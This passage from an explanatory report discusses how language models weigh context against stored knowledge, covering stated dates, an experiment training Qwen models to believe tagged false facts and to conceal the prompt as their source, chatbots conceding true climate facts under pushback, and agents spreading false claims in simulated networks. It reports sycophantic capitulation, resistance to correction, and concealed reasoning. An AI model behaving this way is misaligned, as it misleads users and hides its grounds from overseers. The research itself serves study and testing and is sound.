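Developers can also put the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff in its instructions. This treats the first factor, because it gives the model a reason to lower its prior odds before it reads any evidence.

Suppose an office changes hands, on average, in one year out of five, and a model was 99 per cent sure who held it at the training cutoff. If the date in its instructions is two years later, the model should now be only about 63 per cent sure (0.99 × 0.8²). A single report that is 20 times as probable if someone new has taken over would lower this to 8 per cent. If the model had ignored the date, the same report would have left it 83 per cent sure of the old name.

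A stated date should also help a model that assigns some probability to its context being staged. If that probability is 5 per cent, no amount of evidence in the context could overcome prior odds of more than 20 to 1, but the date has reduced the odds to less than 2 to 1. The date need not make the model more likely to accept false claims in general, since the fact that two years have passed is no reason to doubt where somebody was born.

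Models don't reliably make this adjustment. The OLMo 2 model that repeated the year given in its instructions hardly changed its verb tenses, and Gemini 3 treated Alice Blair's newsletter as fiction despite having the right date. In the test by Walters and colleagues, some answers were outdated even though the prompts gave the date. A more direct test would ask a model the same questions with and without telling it its cutoff date, and would include facts that never change to check for over-acceptance.

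### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to believe any claim in one marked part of its prompt, an extreme form of reliance on context. They wanted a quick way to give models false beliefs for safety tests. Synthetic document fine-tuning can also give models false beliefs, but it needs a new round of training for each set of claims.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a bank of 10,280 false facts on 31 subjects, each with a true counterpart. The facts fall into four kinds:

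| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts very strong knowledge | Light travels more slowly than sound in air |
| Subtle: only an expert would notice | Newton's *Principia* stated his second law as F = ma |
| Before the cutoff: a wrong version of a real event | CERN announced the Higgs boson with a mass of 122.5 GeV/c² |
| After the cutoff: an invented recent event | In March 2026 CERN announced a new fundamental force |

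For each training fact, other Claude models wrote about 500 documents that treated it as true. The researchers put the fact in a tag before each document and trained the model, usually Qwen3-8B, to predict the document. The main version used 1,025 facts and nearly half a million documents. Some documents had true facts in the tag, so that the tag itself would not signal a falsehood. They also trained the model to answer ordinary questions as it had before when given no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact.

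A second stage used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

The main tests used 25 false facts that the model had not seen in training. Some questions required the model to use the false fact in a practical task, a chain of inference or a rough estimate. For example, one tag said that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the model had to plan a trip to Canada's capital with the altitude in mind. Other questions assumed the truth, or told the model twice that it was wrong. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the false fact and did not cite the prompt as its source.

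Belief in new facts grew steadily with the number of facts in training. On simple questions it rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. For three of the four kinds, the model used the fact in inferences and estimates nearly as often as models trained on 10,000 documents about that single fact.

Facts dated after the cutoff were the exception, and the model resisted them on every test. It resisted egregious facts mainly when the researchers challenged them, and probably for a different reason. An egregious fact conflicts with much of what the model has stored, so its prior odds are very low. A fact about March 2026 conflicts with almost nothing, but the model's only source for it was the prompt, and citing the prompt counted as a failure.

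Model size also mattered. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the false fact about 90 per cent of the time, but it acted on the fact without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. The larger model seems to have mostly learned to comply with the tag. Reinforcement learning made the smaller models cite the prompt less often, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it may have taught them not to mention the prompt without strengthening the belief.

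Inside the tag, the training almost completely removed the model's ability to tell false facts from true ones. The original model had clearly separated them on the count described earlier, of words meaning something like "false" in the middle layers. The trained model averaged 0.013 on that count for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

The effect also extended to other false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag, for which the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The model's ability to judge what exists was less impaired than that of the models trained on a single fact. It gave invented things an 11.6 per cent chance of being real, about a third of the average for those models.

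The model that believed its tag too easily also resisted correction from users. The original model kept a false fact after two rebuttals in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the trained model and 55 per cent for the version with reinforcement learning. In one case, an OLMo model trained in the same way had a tag saying that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user pointed out that Apple's own history page gives Cupertino in 1976, the model attributed the discrepancy to a rebranding in 2006.

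The two rebuttals were bare assertions, so a model with good grounds for its claim could reasonably resist them. Here the model's only ground was one sentence in its prompt. Because it accepted that sentence too readily, it resisted the rebuttals in a way that closely resembled the second factor. A developer who trains a model to trust the company's own documents could get the same result if one of those documents is wrong.

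### Giving way to users and to other models

Current models accept too much even without such training. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of how well chatbots hold on to climate science. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story, reports that researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and the researchers could push some into denying that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change.

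In *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, Das (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Roughly eight in ten of the models' concessions came at the first sign of disagreement, so simple disagreement accounts for about 26 points of the drop.

Simple disagreement is very weak evidence. Suppose that users object to half of wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. An objection is then five times as likely when the answer is wrong, and a model that was 99 per cent confident should still be 95 per cent confident after an objection. If the model abandons its answer, it is either far less confident than it should be or responding to something other than evidence, such as a tendency to agree that it learned in training.

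The challenges covered only true memories and false objections, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score. Another part of the study tested judgement more directly, by asking whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Global Issues gives scores of only 71 to 77 per cent for the strongest models. Training such models to follow evidence more closely would not help much if they misjudged whether it supported or contradicted a claim.

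Other models can be at least as persuasive as users. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, set up groups of six agents, each run by a language model. One agent promoted a false claim about something the researchers had invented, and the other five had to judge it for themselves. In each of ten rounds, the agents did the following:

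1. They searched a simulated web.
2. They stated whether they accepted the claim, and sent their reasons to their neighbours.
3. They updated a private summary of what they had learned.
4. They published a supporting article if they accepted the claim.

The researchers used 540 claims and three patterns of connection between the agents. The last column gives the average over the three patterns:

| Model | Accepts the claim when asked alone | Accepts it after ten rounds |
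|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Some of this acceptance is understandable, since people who search for a new product and find several articles about it usually conclude that it exists. But these articles all went back to one source, so together they provided little more evidence than a single article. Yu and colleagues found that acceptance stayed high even when the honest agents published nothing, which means republication was not the main cause.

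Comparing acceptance rates by plausibility gives a better measure of the agents' judgement. Averaged over four Qwen models, the agents accepted 97.8 per cent of the most plausible claims and 82.4 per cent of those the researchers classed as impossible, so they discriminated only slightly. The Claude models accepted far fewer claims, but because all 540 were false, this could reflect either good judgement or a general distrust of anything new.

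Instructions helped very little. Reminding the agents to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance from 84.4 to 79.7 per cent in one set of trials. Labelling the web's original pages as official lowered it to 83.4 per cent.

### What remains when the context is removed

Context-aware decoding does not change the stored claim. With no document, the two scores in the formula are the same number *s*, and (1 + α)*s* − α*s* is *s*, so LLaMA would go back to saying that Argentina had won two World Cups. Putting a date in the instructions doesn't change what the model has stored either, so a developer who relies on these methods has to supply the right text in every conversation.

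Training a model to believe false facts when a tag is in the prompt can also make it believe them without the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents alone, its belief score without the tag was 0.56, almost as high as its best score with one. When they added the ordinary questions and kept the training gentle, the model believed the false facts without the tag no more than it had before training.

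The problem is harder for agents that keep notes, because their context persists. Halfway through some trials, Yu and colleagues removed the agent that was promoting the false claim, but left its articles on the web and the other agents' summaries in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility.

Active correction reduced acceptance much more than silence did. After the promoter had gone, refuting articles on the simulated web lowered acceptance to 57.1 per cent, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8 per cent. These agents were fairly open to contrary evidence, at least when it reached them directly. To find out whether the agents judged the correction or just followed the latest message, researchers would also have to send them a false correction of a true claim.
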